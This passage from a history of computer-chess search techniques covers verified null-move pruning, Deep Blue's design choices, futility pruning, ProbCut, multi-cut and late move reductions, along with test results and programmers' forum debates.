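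This also detects zugzwang, where passing would be better than moving. If passing reached beta but no legal move does, the program restores the missing ply and searches again. Goetsch and Campbell had hinted at a verification search against zugzwang in 1990, and Stefan Plenkner had proposed one in 1995.

On the 138 tactical positions at ten plies, verified pruning with R = 3 searched 1.45 billion positions, fewer than standard R = 2, and solved 71 problems, as many as R = 1. Its advantage was clearest where a null-move search is most likely to miss something. Genesis searched 434 positions containing a mate in four, each to eight plies:

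| Method | Mates found, of 434 |
|---|---|
| Standard, R = 1 | 433 |
| Standard, R = 2 | 385 |
| Standard, R = 3 | 379 |
| Verified, R = 3 | 431 |

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu then played 100 games between two versions of Genesis, at 60 minutes per game. The version with verified R = 3 scored 68.5 points against the version with standard R = 2, an advantage of about 135 Elo. That is a convincing win even with a margin of error of about 60 points. But the two versions differed in R as well as in verification, and neither standard R = 3 nor Heinz's adaptive scheme was tested in a match. The result also comes from self-play in a single research engine.

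Hyatt found no similar benefit from verification in Crafty. In June 2009 he reported tests on a computer cluster in the forum thread *verified null move*. After a successful null-move test, Crafty ran an ordinary search of the same position, 3 to 6 plies shallower than normal, and cut off only if that search also reached beta. Hyatt varied both the reduction and the minimum remaining depth for verification. Crafty performed better the less it verified. With the best settings, it only regained its original rating, because it was hardly verifying at all.

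Another participant, jwes, suggested using verification only in the endgames where Crafty normally made no null moves. Hyatt tried that too and found it gained nothing or lost a couple of points.

These were not exact repetitions of the 2002 experiment. Hyatt verified with a separate, much shallower search, whereas David-Tabibi and Netanyahu reduced the depth by one ply and continued searching. The programmer BubbaTough, who had worked on the question for a long time, wrote in the same thread that most forms of verification hurt slightly, but that with a lot of work one could break even or do a little better. BubbaTough kept verification anyway because it prevented ugly mistakes. It also seemed more useful against humans, who like to lock the pawns against a computer and so create zugzwang with many pieces still on the board.

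Stockfish 1.3, whose code another participant posted, still verified its null-move cutoffs when at least six plies remained. It also used R = 3 when five or more plies remained and R = 2 below that, much as Heinz had proposed.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Pruning* cites a remark by Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's original authors, that verification has almost nothing to do with zugzwang. If Costalba is right, verification mainly catches threats that the shallow search missed. A deeper null-move search misses fewer of them, which may be why a method that looked very good at ten plies in 2002 gave Crafty no benefit on the faster computers of 2009.

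### Why Deep Blue did without it

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not use null-move pruning. Its designers knew about the method, since one of them, Murray Campbell, had written the 1990 paper with Goetsch.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine designed with other priorities. Its 480 custom chips examined about 200 million positions per second. In a 12-ply search, software on ordinary processors searched the first eight plies, and the chips searched the last four and ran the quiescence search. The software examined less than 1% of the positions, so the team could make it as selective as they liked without slowing the machine. They used that freedom to extend forcing lines to about 40 plies.

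Hsu put chess knowledge ahead of speed because Kasparov had exploited Deep Blue's weaknesses in their 1996 match. Time before the rematch was also short. Building the software's full set of extensions into the chips seemed too risky, although some experiments suggested it would make the machine considerably stronger.

Diepeveen (2001), who was not on the team, suggested further reasons in a forum message for why Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning. Deep Blue already searched deeper than its rivals, and its chips had no transposition tables, which Diepeveen considered more important than the null move and the obvious thing to fix first. Diepeveen also wrote that scientists at the time knew little about the null move and considered it dubious, but that is hard to believe of the Deep Blue team, given Campbell's paper.

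The chips' short searches were probably another obstacle to null-move pruning. With four plies left, a null-move search with R = 2 is only one ply deep, too shallow to detect most threats. The software part of the search was deep enough to use it, and Diepeveen argued in 1997 that null moves and good transposition tables would let a machine of that speed search 18 or 20 plies deep. By his account, others on the newsgroup ridiculed the idea. Nobody tested it on Deep Blue, so Deep Blue's victory shows only that a machine with that much hardware could win without null-move pruning.

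### A sudden gain or a gradual one

In November 2000, programmers on a computer chess forum argued over whether the null move had been a revolution in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science. Moreland (2000) thought that Donninger's article, regardless of what others had published before, led non-professional programmers to adopt the null move enthusiastically, and that their programs immediately became much stronger.

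Moreland compared earlier authors on the null move to people who describe nitroglycerine as a heart medicine and forget to mention that it explodes. Beal's article would not have prompted Moreland to add forward pruning. Donninger's article was the one that made the null move look like more than an academic curiosity.

Moreland doubted that the top level had changed, because the leading programmers either already had the null move or had other ways of handling the problem. Joe Besogn, who was arguing the other side, gave the example of Richard Lang and Ed Schröder, professional programmers who had been pruning selectively all along by applying chess knowledge at each position. Besogn had read that Schröder still did not use the null move in 2000.

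According to Besogn, Hyatt saw the null move as an ordinary development over about 15 years, from Kaissa through Berliner and Beal to Donninger. Hyatt's reply that day fits this description. He said more than one academic program had used the null move in the early 1980s. He also recalled that recursive null move with R = 2 had added about 50 Elo in his last large match between versions of his program with and without it, which he did not consider "a wild jump".

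Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because Hyatt was describing how the idea developed, while Moreland was describing what happened when many programmers adopted it at once. Hyatt said he could not answer for the amateurs. They do seem to disagree about the size of the gain, but Moreland gave no figure, and Hyatt's was a recollection of a test on one engine.

Championship results do not settle the matter. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wrote in 2002 that forward-pruning programs had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992. But the tournament was then held only every few years, and they cite reports on three events, in 1992, 1995 and 1999. Those reports do not cover the next championship, which Deep Junior won in 2002.

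The claim is also about forward pruning in general. Schröder's program won the title in 1992, without null moves if Besogn was right. Fritz won it in 1995. According to the ICCA Journal's *Vol. 22, No. 3* (1999), Shredder took it from Fritz in 1999, after a play-off against Moreland's engine, Ferret. By then the null move was widely accepted. A reviewer in the same issue ranked it with minimax, alpha-beta and the transposition table as one of the four foundations of game-tree search.

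Heinz dates the end of brute-force dominance to around 1990, when the null move became popular on microcomputers. That may be true of programs for ordinary computers, but special-purpose machines such as Deep Thought and Deep Blue remained at or near the top until 1997. The titles therefore show that selective programs could win tournaments, but not that the null move made the strongest machine suddenly stronger. The Swedish SSDF rating lists from throughout the 1990s are better evidence on that point.

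Hyatt's experience with Crafty suggests that even a single engine might not have improved all at once. He started with recursive R = 2 when Crafty searched five or six plies in fast games, and the pruning hid mate threats that a beginner could have spotted. He switched between R = 1 and R = 2 for at least a year. The failures almost vanished only when faster computers let Crafty search ten plies or more.

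## Futility pruning and ProbCut

Most positions in a search tree lie within a ply or two of the leaves, where even a null-move search takes a lot of computation for a single pruning decision. Futility pruning uses only the static score to decide whether to prune, as the rules of the 1970s did, but it applies only near the end of a line and includes a safety margin. ProbCut runs a shallow search and uses a statistical model to predict what a deeper search would return. It worked very well in Othello but had at most modest success in chess.

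### Futility pruning near the leaves

Suppose an engine has one ply left to search. After the side to move plays a quiet move, the quiescence search begins, and the opponent may "stand pat" there, which means making no capture and accepting the static score. A quiet move wins no material, so it can change that score only by a positional amount, such as the value of a better-placed knight. If the side to move is further below alpha than that, the opponent can refute any quiet move by standing pat. The engine can therefore skip all the quiet moves when

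static score + margin ≤ alpha.

*Futility Pruning at Frontier Nodes* (Heinz, 1999) points out that standing pat amounts to a null-move test of zero depth. With futility pruning, the engine predicts that the opponent will pass this test and skips the work of reaching it.

The engine still searches checks and any captures that might win enough material. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Futility Pruning*, engines switch the method off when the side to move is in check or when alpha or beta is close to a checkmate score, because they would otherwise miss some mates. Tord Romstad found that if an early engine, Gothmog, skipped every move in a position, it could conclude that there were no legal moves and score the position as stalemate.

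Heinz (1999), in *Related Work*, traces the earliest published measurements of futility pruning to Jonathan Schaeffer's 1986 doctoral thesis. Ye and Marsland confirmed them for Chinese chess in 1992. But Marsland and Björnsson warn that even when futility pruning reduces the number of positions searched, it often fails to save time, depending on the implementation.

### Larger margins and reverse futility pruning

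With two plies left, the argument from standing pat breaks down. A quiet move such as the knight fork described earlier may win a piece in the quiescence search. Heinz (1998) nevertheless extended futility pruning to this depth by using a margin large enough to cover most such threats. Heinz also added a cautious form of razoring with three plies left. In *Theory* (1999), Heinz bases the tests on the material balance instead of the full static score:

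| Plies left | Margin | Action if material + margin ≤ alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least two pawns | Skip quiet moves and small captures |
| 2 | A rook, or a rook and a pawn | Skip quiet moves and small captures |
| 3 | A queen, or a queen and a pawn | Search one ply less, using the rule for two plies |

DarkThought, Heinz's engine, did not apply the rules for two or three remaining plies if the previous move had caused an extension. It also did not use razoring when the opponent had three pieces or fewer.

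In a common modern version of razoring, when a position's static score is far below alpha, the engine goes straight to the quiescence search. If that search also fails to reach alpha, the engine accepts the result and doesn't search the position further. Razoring takes a little more computation than futility pruning, but it checks whether captures can raise the score enough.

Reverse futility pruning applies the same reasoning to good positions. The engine cuts off without trying any move when

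static score − margin ≥ beta.

Marsland and Björnsson also call a version of this rule razoring. In a 1998 forum message, the chess programmer Christophe Theron described another version, in which the engine prunes if its score reaches beta and the opponent threatens nothing. He saw this as the null-move idea without the search, and advised using it only deep in the tree because it is less accurate than a real null move.

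An example engine scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Its futility margins are 200 with one ply left and 500 with two, and its reverse margin is 100 for each ply left. Alpha is 50 and beta is 51.

Suppose White is to move and the static score is −180. With one ply left, adding the margin of 200 gives 20, which is below alpha, so the engine skips White's quiet moves. It still tries capturing a knight, because gaining 300 centipawns would raise the score to 120. With two plies left, the margin is 500 and the sum is 320, so the engine searches every move. If the static score were −480, the sum at two plies would be 20, and the engine would skip the quiet moves there too.

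Now suppose White's static score is 380. With three plies left, 380 − 300 = 80, which is above beta, so the engine cuts off without searching. With four plies left, 380 − 400 = −20, which is below beta, so it has to search.

### A series of small gains

In Heinz's tests with DarkThought, extended futility pruning made the search trees 10 to 20% smaller on average than ordinary futility pruning did, with hardly any loss of tactical strength at a fixed depth. Limited razoring shrank the trees by another 5 to 15% in searches of more than ten plies.

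Searching a tree 10 to 20% smaller is equivalent to having 11 to 25% more thinking time. Pohl's test of Torch 3, in which 30% more time was worth 20 Elo, suggests a gain of perhaps 8 to 17 points from extended futility pruning. This is only a rough guide because Torch is a much later engine, but Richard Delorme gives a similar figure in *Only alphabeta engine*, a forum thread that OttoLau started in 2025. Futility pruning was worth 18 Elo in Delorme's simple engine, Dumb, compared with 92 for null-move pruning and 50 for razoring. Delorme gave no test conditions, and his list does not show how much of a gain methods share when they prune many of the same positions.

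King (1998), in *Extended Futility Pruning*, asked other programmers on a newsgroup whether they had tried Heinz's method. Chris Whittington replied that the engine CSTal already pruned this way, and more extensively.

In 2004 Cesar Contreras complained that extended futility pruning reduced the number of positions searched but made the engine play worse. Romstad answered that Heinz's version hadn't worked for him either until he added conditions, including never pruning if either of the last two moves had caused an extension.

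Stockfish's developers are still adjusting the margins. After the engine received a new evaluation network, they made futility pruning more aggressive. The test results in NextChessMove's *Refine futility pruning for parent nodes* work out to a gain of just under 3 Elo over 33,848 fast games and just under 4 over 22,272 slower ones. In April 2025 the developers removed a term from the formula for reverse futility pruning. In NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-2038* (2025), the simpler version lost 268 more games than it won out of 483,456, a difference of about 0.2 Elo. These changes look like gradual tuning, and none of the published measurements shows a jump in strength.

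### How ProbCut works

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and turning over any opposing discs they trap, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Having to move is often a disadvantage, so null-move pruning does not work. Michael Buro, who wrote the Othello program Logistello, needed a different way to prune and published one, ProbCut, in 1995.

ProbCut relies on the fact that shallow and deep searches of the same position tend to return similar scores. In *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, Buro (2000) models the relationship as a straight line with random error:

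v_deep = a · v_shallow + b + e.

The program searches many positions to both depths, and linear regression on the results gives a and b. The error e has mean zero and standard deviation σ, which measures how much the deep score typically differs from the prediction.

During a game, when the program reaches a position with the deeper depth left to search, it runs the shallow search first. It cuts off if the predicted deep score exceeds beta by at least t standard deviations:

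a · v_shallow + b ≥ beta + tσ,

or equivalently

v_shallow ≥ (beta + tσ − b) / a.

The cutoff is wrong only if the error is below −tσ. If errors are normally distributed, the deep score has at least an 84% chance of reaching beta for t = 1 and at least a 93% chance for t = 1.5. A higher t makes cutoffs safer but less frequent.

Suppose a program scores positions in discs and regression gives a = 1, b = 0.5 and σ = 3. If beta is 4 and t is 1.5, the shallow search has to return at least 4 + 4.5 − 0.5 = 8. If it returns exactly 8, the predicted deep score is 8.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above beta, and the program cuts off. If it returns 6, the predicted deep score is 6.5. The deep score would still reach 4 about 80% of the time, but that isn't safe enough, so the program runs the full search.

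ProbCut can also reject a position as too bad when the prediction is at least tσ below alpha. Null-move pruning can't do this, because a real move may still be good even if passing gives a poor score. Both of ProbCut's tests use minimal windows.

The first version of ProbCut in Logistello used a four-ply search to predict the result of an eight-ply one. Buro equates two extra plies of full-width search in Othello with a roughly tenfold increase in speed, so the four-ply search should take about a hundredth of the time of the eight-ply search it may replace. Buro chose t = 1.5 by experiment. With ProbCut, Logistello scored 74% in 70 games against its full-width version, or about 180 Elo. The margin of error is wide, from about 100 to 290 Elo, and this was self-play, but even 100 Elo is a large gain for a few lines of code.

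### Multi-ProbCut and Logistello

Buro's later version, Multi-ProbCut, tests for cuts at several depths. If a four-ply search does not justify cutting an eight-ply search, the program can still use three-ply searches to cut five-ply searches further down the tree. Multi-ProbCut also uses separate thresholds for the opening and the middlegame, and deepens its shallow searches one ply at a time to reject extreme positions early. The largest cut in Logistello used a five-ply search to predict the result of a seventeen-ply one.

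Multi-ProbCut scored about 72% against the original ProbCut over 140 games. Against full-width search it scored about 80%, a 240 Elo advantage, and looked five to seven plies further ahead in the lines it selected. It matched full-width search with only a twenty-fifth of the time. By Buro's equivalence, that difference in time equals nearly three plies of full-width search.

These results are not entirely consistent. If the two separate gains added up, Multi-ProbCut would have scored about 88% against full-width search. The small number of games may explain the discrepancy, but it is also a reason not to add up the gains from successive improvements.

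In August 1997 Logistello, running on an ordinary PC, beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to nil. ProbCut was only part of the reason. Buro had also rebuilt the evaluation function, fitting about 1.2 million weights to several million positions, which improved play about as much as searching two plies deeper or running ten times as fast. The more accurate evaluation probably also helped ProbCut by reducing σ, which lets a program cut at a lower shallow score.

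ProbCut and Multi-ProbCut each brought a large, sudden improvement to Logistello. Other Othello programmers adopted the method. Gunnar Andersson explained in 1999 that the program Zebra used it, with a separate standard deviation for each combination of depth pair and game stage.

### Why chess gained less

ProbCut does not depend on the rules of Othello, and Buro suggested in 2000 that it might improve chess programs too. Researchers at the University of Alberta had tried it in chess in 1997, but set the thresholds too cautiously and got poor results. Jiang and Buro tried again with Hyatt's engine Crafty and reported the results in *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*.

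They suggest two reasons why chess is harder. The null move already prunes many of the same positions, and a shallow chess search is more likely to make a serious error, which increases σ. To set up the model, they had Crafty search about 2,700 positions from real games to each depth up to ten plies or so, with null-move pruning on, and compared the scores:

| Depths compared | Stage | σ, in centipawns | Correlation |
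|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 plies | Middlegame | 55.8 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 plies | Endgame | 51.8 | 0.94 |
| 4 and 8 plies | Middlegame | 82 | 0.82 |
| 4 and 8 plies | Endgame | 75 | 0.90 |

In the middlegame, a correlation of 0.82 means that the four-ply score accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the eight-ply score. At t = 1.5, the prediction has to exceed beta by 123 centipawns, more than a pawn, before Crafty can cut. These figures make the shallow search look more accurate than it is, because Jiang and Buro 's regression left out the positions, about one in a thousand, where the eight-ply search found a checkmate that the four-ply search had missed.

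With t = 1.5, ProbCut did not make Crafty any faster. With t = 1, Crafty searched 11.6 plies in 30 seconds instead of 11.5, and its match results were no better or worse.

Jiang and Buro then switched off null-move pruning in both versions and played another 64 games. ProbCut won 40–24, a difference of about 90 Elo. So ProbCut does work in chess, but most of its benefit seems to disappear when null-move pruning already provides it. The gain is also only half of what ProbCut achieved in Logistello, which fits the idea that chess scores are harder to predict. But the margins of error for the two matches overlap, and Jiang and Buro give no matching values of σ for Othello, so the evidence for the null-move explanation is better. Results from shogi (Japanese chess) also fit that explanation, since ProbCut improved search there and shogi programs had previously made little use of forward pruning.

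Multi-ProbCut did better in Crafty. Jiang and Buro used five pairs of depths, from two and six plies up to four and ten, and used null-move pruning for the shallowest positions. With Multi-ProbCut, Crafty searched 12.0 plies deep, and the best settings scored 59.4% over 64 games, equivalent to an advantage of about 66 Elo.

However, that was the best score from a series of matches with different thresholds, so luck probably inflated it. The ten fast matches with different endgame thresholds averaged 53.4%, a gain of about 24 Elo. The six slower matches with different middlegame thresholds averaged 57.2%, a gain of 50 Elo. In slower games against Yace, an unrelated engine, Crafty's score rose from 50.8% to about 56%. These results suggest a real but moderate gain.

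According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Hyatt's tests of Multi-ProbCut in Crafty were inconclusive at first, and later it did somewhat worse in every test. Delorme's engine Dumb gains 8 Elo from ProbCut, less than half of what it gains from futility pruning. ProbCut transformed Logistello but was a minor refinement in engines that already had another way to find most of the same cutoffs.

### Multi-cut pruning

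Multi-cut pruning also predicts a deep result from shallow searches, but it relies on how many moves are good instead of how high the score is. Björnsson and Marsland's *Multi-Cut αβ-Pruning in Game-Tree Search* applies it at positions where a cutoff is likely. The engine searches the first m moves r plies less deeply than normal, and if at least c of them reach beta, it cuts off. If one of those moves would fall below beta at full depth, the cutoff is still correct as long as any other move would reach it.

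Björnsson and Marsland directly tested what Beal called stability on 100,000 positions where their engine, TheTurk, expected a cutoff. The engine was wrong in 2.5% of them. In a search two plies shallower, an average of 20.6 moves had reached beta in positions where the cutoff occurred, compared with 0.17 in positions where it did not.

They settled on ten moves, three cutoffs and a reduction of two plies. On a set of more than a thousand tactical problems, TheTurk then searched 18% fewer positions and solved 99.1% as many problems as before. It already used the null move, so this saving was in addition to the null move's. When they required only two cutoffs, TheTurk searched 40% fewer positions but solved fewer problems than with three. They switched the method off in endgames, where a player often has few good moves.

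A program using multi-cut scored 46, 42, 43.5 and 43 points in four 80-game matches played at different speeds. Björnsson and Marsland put the gain at about 35 Elo but said they needed more games to determine it exactly. The combined score of 54.5% has a margin of error of more than 30 Elo points either way, so the true gain might be close to zero. Marsland and Björnsson wrote soon afterwards that some of the strongest chess programs were using multi-cut or Heinz's methods, but there is no sign of a jump in playing strength in either report.

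The settings of these methods also depend on one another and on the rest of the engine. In *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess*, David-Tabibi, Koppel and Netanyahu (2010) used a genetic algorithm to choose 18 values for null-move, futility and multi-cut pruning and for extensions in Falcon, an engine whose developers had tuned its search settings by hand for eight years. The algorithm started from random settings and repeatedly combined and altered the most successful ones. After 50 generations, the resulting version played level with the hand-tuned Falcon, scoring 152.5 to 147.5.

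The evolved version of Falcon scored 714 out of 1,000 against ten versions with random settings, an advantage of 159 Elo. Some of the random settings switched off null-move or multi-cut pruning, so not all of that difference comes from fine-tuning. But all the versions used the same evaluation function and code for every method.

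## Late move reductions

Null-move pruning saves work in positions that are good enough for a cutoff. Late move reductions (LMR) save work in the opposite kind of position, where no move beats alpha and ordinary alpha-beta has to search every legal move to prove it. The engine searches the first few moves in its ordered list to the normal depth. If none of them is good enough, it searches the rest less deeply, on the assumption that they will fail too. Jonatan Pettersson, who wrote the hobby engine Mediocre, pointed out in *Late move reduction (LMR)* (2007) that LMR and null-move pruning should therefore seldom overlap, unlike ProbCut and null-move pruning in chess.

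### The procedure

LMR changes the loop in which the engine tries the legal moves. A simple version, close to Pettersson's, looks like this:

```
for each legal move, most promising first:

    if this is the fourth move or later, and depth >= 3,
       and not in check, and the move is quiet:
        value = -search(-alpha - 1, -alpha, depth - 2)
        if value <= alpha:
            go on to the next move

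    search the move as usual, to depth - 1
```

A quiet move here is one that does not capture, promote or give check. An ordinary search goes to depth − 1 after each move, so depth − 2 is a reduction of one ply.

Suppose Black is to move with eight plies left, and alpha is 0.3 of a pawn. The engine first searches the move from the transposition table, a capture and a killer move, each seven plies deep, and none scores above 0.3. It searches the fourth move, a quiet rook move, only six plies deep with a minimal window, and that move doesn't beat 0.3 either. The fifth move, a pawn push, scores above 0.3 in the same kind of six-ply search, so the engine searches it again, seven plies deep. If the deeper score is also above 0.3, the push becomes the best move so far. Otherwise, the engine goes on to the next move.

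Fruit, an engine by Fabien Letouzey, did much to popularize the method in 2005. Its search code, *search_full.cpp*, also searches the first three moves at normal depth and reduces later quiet moves by one ply. Fruit does not reduce moves along the principal variation, the line of play it currently considers best for both sides. It also scores each move using the history heuristic and reduces only moves that score below 60%. This last condition gave the method its original name, "history pruning".

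### Why good ordering makes the bet sound

Tord Romstad, who wrote the engine Glaurung, explained the idea on a forum in July 2005. In a program with reasonably good move ordering, a cutoff comes from one of the first few moves or not at all. Each early move that fails to cause a cutoff is therefore evidence that the whole position is bad.

That evidence can be strong. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that half of all positions contain one move good enough for a cutoff, and that the engine places that move among its first three 98% of the time. After three failures, the chance that a later move would succeed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%. If the engine instead ordered its 35 moves at random, the chance would still be 48%, and reducing the later moves would be too risky.

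Some late moves are riskier to reduce than others. Romstad wrote in October 2005 that blindly reducing all of them shrinks the tree dramatically but is far too dangerous. Most programmers exempted captures, promotions, checks and any move that the engine extends. Some also exempted moves that advance a passed pawn or increase the pressure on the enemy king. Pettersson's first version exempted only captures and positions in check, and it still beat Mediocre without LMR by 67 points to 33. The improvement took only a few lines of code and is clear even with a margin of error of about 60 Elo.

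Romstad's own refinement uses the null move to find threats. The knight fork from earlier, which attacks a queen and a rook, captures nothing, so it may come late in the move list, where the engine searches it to a reduced depth. In the position after the fork, the engine lets the other side pass, and the knight takes the queen. The capturing piece is the one that just moved, which suggests that its move created a threat. In such cases, Glaurung abandoned the reduced search and searched the move to full depth.

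### What the second search can repair

Unlike a plausible-move generator, LMR does not discard any moves. If a reduced move scores better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. As with null-move pruning, a later round of iterative deepening may also find what the shallow search missed.

A second search takes time, however. In the forum thread *LMR prescription*, the developer cdani warned that reducing moves that later turn out to be good adds many positions to the search, because the engine keeps finding contradictions between its shallow and deep results.

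The engine also searches a move again only if the shallow result looks good, so it may never re-search a quiet move whose benefits appear slowly. Vincent Diepeveen, the author of the engine Diep, raised this objection in October 2005. Reductions add up along a line, so if a plan takes five quiet moves and the engine reduces each by a ply, it searches that plan five plies less deeply. Diepeveen described an engine comparing a main line of 15 plies with an alternative it had searched to only eight. He estimated that LMR let Diep search two plies deeper but delayed its discovery of better positional moves by six or seven plies. He thought the trade was good in blitz games but crippling in slow ones.

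Diepeveen also reported that when he switched off the whole method in Fruit, the engine played no worse against Diep in slow games. He did not say how many games he had played. He had used a modified form of LMR himself at the 2005 world championship.

Later evidence is mostly against him. In *Question about Fruit*, a forum thread started by Peter Kasinski, Robert Hyatt wrote that LMR helped as much at a fraction of a second per move as at long thinking times. In 2013, a participant in the thread *Is LMR Sound* wrote that there was little point in debating whether the method worked, because anyone could test it by playing many games, and such tests showed that it did.

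Diepeveen was right that the best settings depend on the speed of play. In August 2025 Stockfish's developers removed a depth-dependent term from the reduction formula, which they had tuned in fast games, because the engine had lost strength in very long ones. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025), the version without the term won two tests of about 54,000 very long games each. Both margins work out to only about 2 Elo.

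### How much to reduce

Early versions reduced every late move by one ply. Engines now usually reduce a move more the later it comes and the more depth remains. The engine Ethereal, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, reduces quiet moves by

0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(move number) / 2.4696

plies. With ten plies left, the formula gives 2.08 for the fourth move and 3.58 for the twentieth, which the engine rounds down to 2 and 3. Other values are:

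| Plies left | Move 4 | Move 10 | Move 20 | Move 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The reduction grows with the logarithm of a move's position in the list, so it increases as much from move 4 to move 8 as from move 16 to move 32. This makes sense if the engine's move ordering is informative near the top of the list and close to arbitrary further down.

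Several engines use formulas of this type. For the twentieth move with ten plies left, Weiss's formula gives a reduction of 3.9 plies before rounding. Stockfish code that a participant posted in Ed Schröder's forum thread *LMR* (2017) gives 3.5. Stockfish then subtracted a ply from this reduction on the principal variation, and elsewhere usually added one if the side to move had not improved its static score.

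These formulas come from trial and error, and their details may matter less than their popularity suggests. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, wrote in *Adjustable search pruning depending on time control* that Komodo's tests had never shown any benefit from including depth in the formula. In 2015 cdani used a list of reductions of at most four plies that depended on the move number.

Hyatt spent four weeks in 2009 trying to tune LMR in Crafty and reported in the thread *LMR revisited* that nothing had helped. He had tried the conditions from Glaurung, Fruit and Toga (an engine based on Fruit), in games ranging from very fast to more than three hours long. After perhaps 25 million games, he concluded that restricting reductions either made no difference or hurt, so reducing more was the only direction left to try. Jon Dart, the author of Arasan, suspected that the result depended on the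 engine's other pruning methods.

In the same thread, Don Dailey described logging the moves for which LMR gave the wrong answer. He made these errors rarer, but his program got slower and no stronger. Minimax was probably already filtering out most of them, as in Lim and Lee's analysis, which would explain why removing them didn't help. Dailey later found a way to avoid the slowdown. In *Branching Factor of top engines*, he credited most of the progress in two versions of Komodo to pruning and reducing more safely without increasing the branching factor.

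### How reductions bring the branching factor below 2

Perfectly ordered alpha-beta has to search all 35 moves at every other ply only, which gives the branching factor of 5.9. Now suppose that at those plies the engine searches three of the 35 moves normally and reduces the other 32 by r plies. The long-run branching factor x then satisfies

3/x² + 32/x^(2+r) = 1.

The first term stands for the three normal moves, each followed by a search two plies shallower. The second stands for the 32 reduced moves, whose searches are a further r plies shallower.

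Null-move pruning can be added to the same calculation. If a pass with R = 3 produces the cutoff wherever one is possible, each pair of turns uses up five plies instead of two, so the exponents become 5 and 5 + r. Solving both equations gives:

| Reduction of the last 32 moves | LMR alone | LMR and null move, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 ply | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 plies | 2.7 | 1.7 |
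| 3 plies | 2.3 | 1.6 |

LMR alone would need to reduce all 32 moves by five plies to reach exactly 2. Together with the null move, a reduction of one ply is enough to go below 2. These are best cases, in which every null move produces a cutoff and no late move needs a second search.

Real engines come close to these figures. Kai Laskos measured how much the search grew with each extra ply on 30 middlegame positions. The average factor was 2.51 for Shredder 6, an engine from 2002, 1.74 for a much later version of Komodo, and 1.53 for a version of Stockfish. At those rates, ten more plies multiply the work by about 10,000 for Shredder 6, 250 for Komodo and 70 for Stockfish. LMR is one of several differences between these engines, but it was the main new method of those years for reducing the work in positions where every move fails.

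A participant in the same thread explained that most of the saving comes from searching moves less deeply, and only a little from searching fewer of them. A factor of 1.8 therefore does not mean that the engine considers 1.8 moves per position.

### A trade secret since 1981

The idea of giving unpromising moves less depth is much older than Fruit. In 1981 David Broughton gave each line in his chess program a budget instead of counting plies. Each move subtracted an amount that depended on its type, and the line ended when the budget ran out. Levy, Broughton and Taylor (1989) published the method as the SEX algorithm, short for "search extension". They had used most of its ideas in commercial products since 1981 but kept them unpublished to protect trade secrets.

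They justified the budget with probabilities. If each move in a line has some probability of being the right one, the probability that the whole line is the main line is the product of the moves' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a program can count a fixed amount against the budget for each move.

Chessprogramming wiki's *SEX Algorithm* lists the points that each kind of move deducted from a search budget. Each round of iterative deepening added 7 or 8 points to the budget. A check or capture used 3 to 7 points, while a dull quiet move used up to 21, or 24 if it went backwards. A budget of 56 points would last for 14 captures at 4 points each but would run out on the third backward move at 24 points each.

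Cyrus 68K, a program Mark Taylor wrote in 1986, came closer to modern LMR. It evaluated and sorted all the moves in a position, then deducted few points from the search budget for the best quiet move and more for the others the further they scored below it. Taylor and his colleagues also ran into a version of the problem that Diepeveen later described. The defender's uninteresting moves could use up the budget before the program had searched the attacker's combination to the end. The team solved this by giving each side its own budget and searching until both had run out.

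Other commercial programmers had their own reductions. Schröder, who wrote Rebel, retired from competition in 2003. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Rebel* page, he then published almost all of the program's workings, including its reductions, and summarised them in a 2004 document, *How Rebel Plays Chess*.

In March 2004 Sergei Markoff posted a message about forward pruning and related techniques on the Computer Chess Club forum, and some programmers later credited him with inventing LMR, including Dann Corbit in the thread about Fruit. Romstad objected that the technique had "been around forever", though almost nobody had believed in it. Corbit conceded that he was probably mistaken and recalled discussing the idea with a Brazilian programmer before 2000. Dailey thought the clear formulation of the method was new, as was how aggressively programmers now applied it.

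### What open source code changed

Romstad recalled recommending LMR on the forum for about a year before anyone else tried it, although a basic version takes only a few minutes to write. He named Pepito as the earliest open-source engine he knew of that used it. The method did not spread at first, even though a description and code were public.

That changed in 2005, when programmers could find it in both Fruit and Glaurung. Between July and November, at least four forum threads opened with questions about history pruning. Romstad answered one with a short explanation and referred readers to the two engines for real code. He suggested "late move reductions" as a better name, because the history scores were not very important and the method did not really prune. In October he wrote that he seemed to be alone in preferring the new name, but by March 2006 Hyatt had used it as a thread title.

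A year later, Pettersson published his version for other hobbyists, and a reader asked whether such a simple scheme might also suit micro-Max, whose author tried to keep the code as short as possible. Stockfish derives from the code of Glaurung 2.1.

Open code seems to have sped up adoption, mainly because Fruit was so strong that programmers had a reason to study it. They could copy its exact conditions for reductions instead of guessing them from a description. Commercial secrecy slowed adoption by keeping Broughton's budget method out of print for eight years.

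Slow hardware is a less likely explanation for the delay. Recursive null-move pruning needed deep searches in Crafty, but Hyatt found that LMR worked even in searches lasting a fraction of a second. A computer of the early 1990s could have examined as many positions as those short searches did, given more time. However, nobody in these discussions tested LMR on such a machine.

### The dispute over history counters

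Fruit's history score was supposed to protect good moves from reduction. If a knight move to f5 had often caused cutoffs, Fruit would search it to full depth even when it came late in the list. But a deep search plays the same move in a huge number of positions that have little in common, and one counter has to cover them all.

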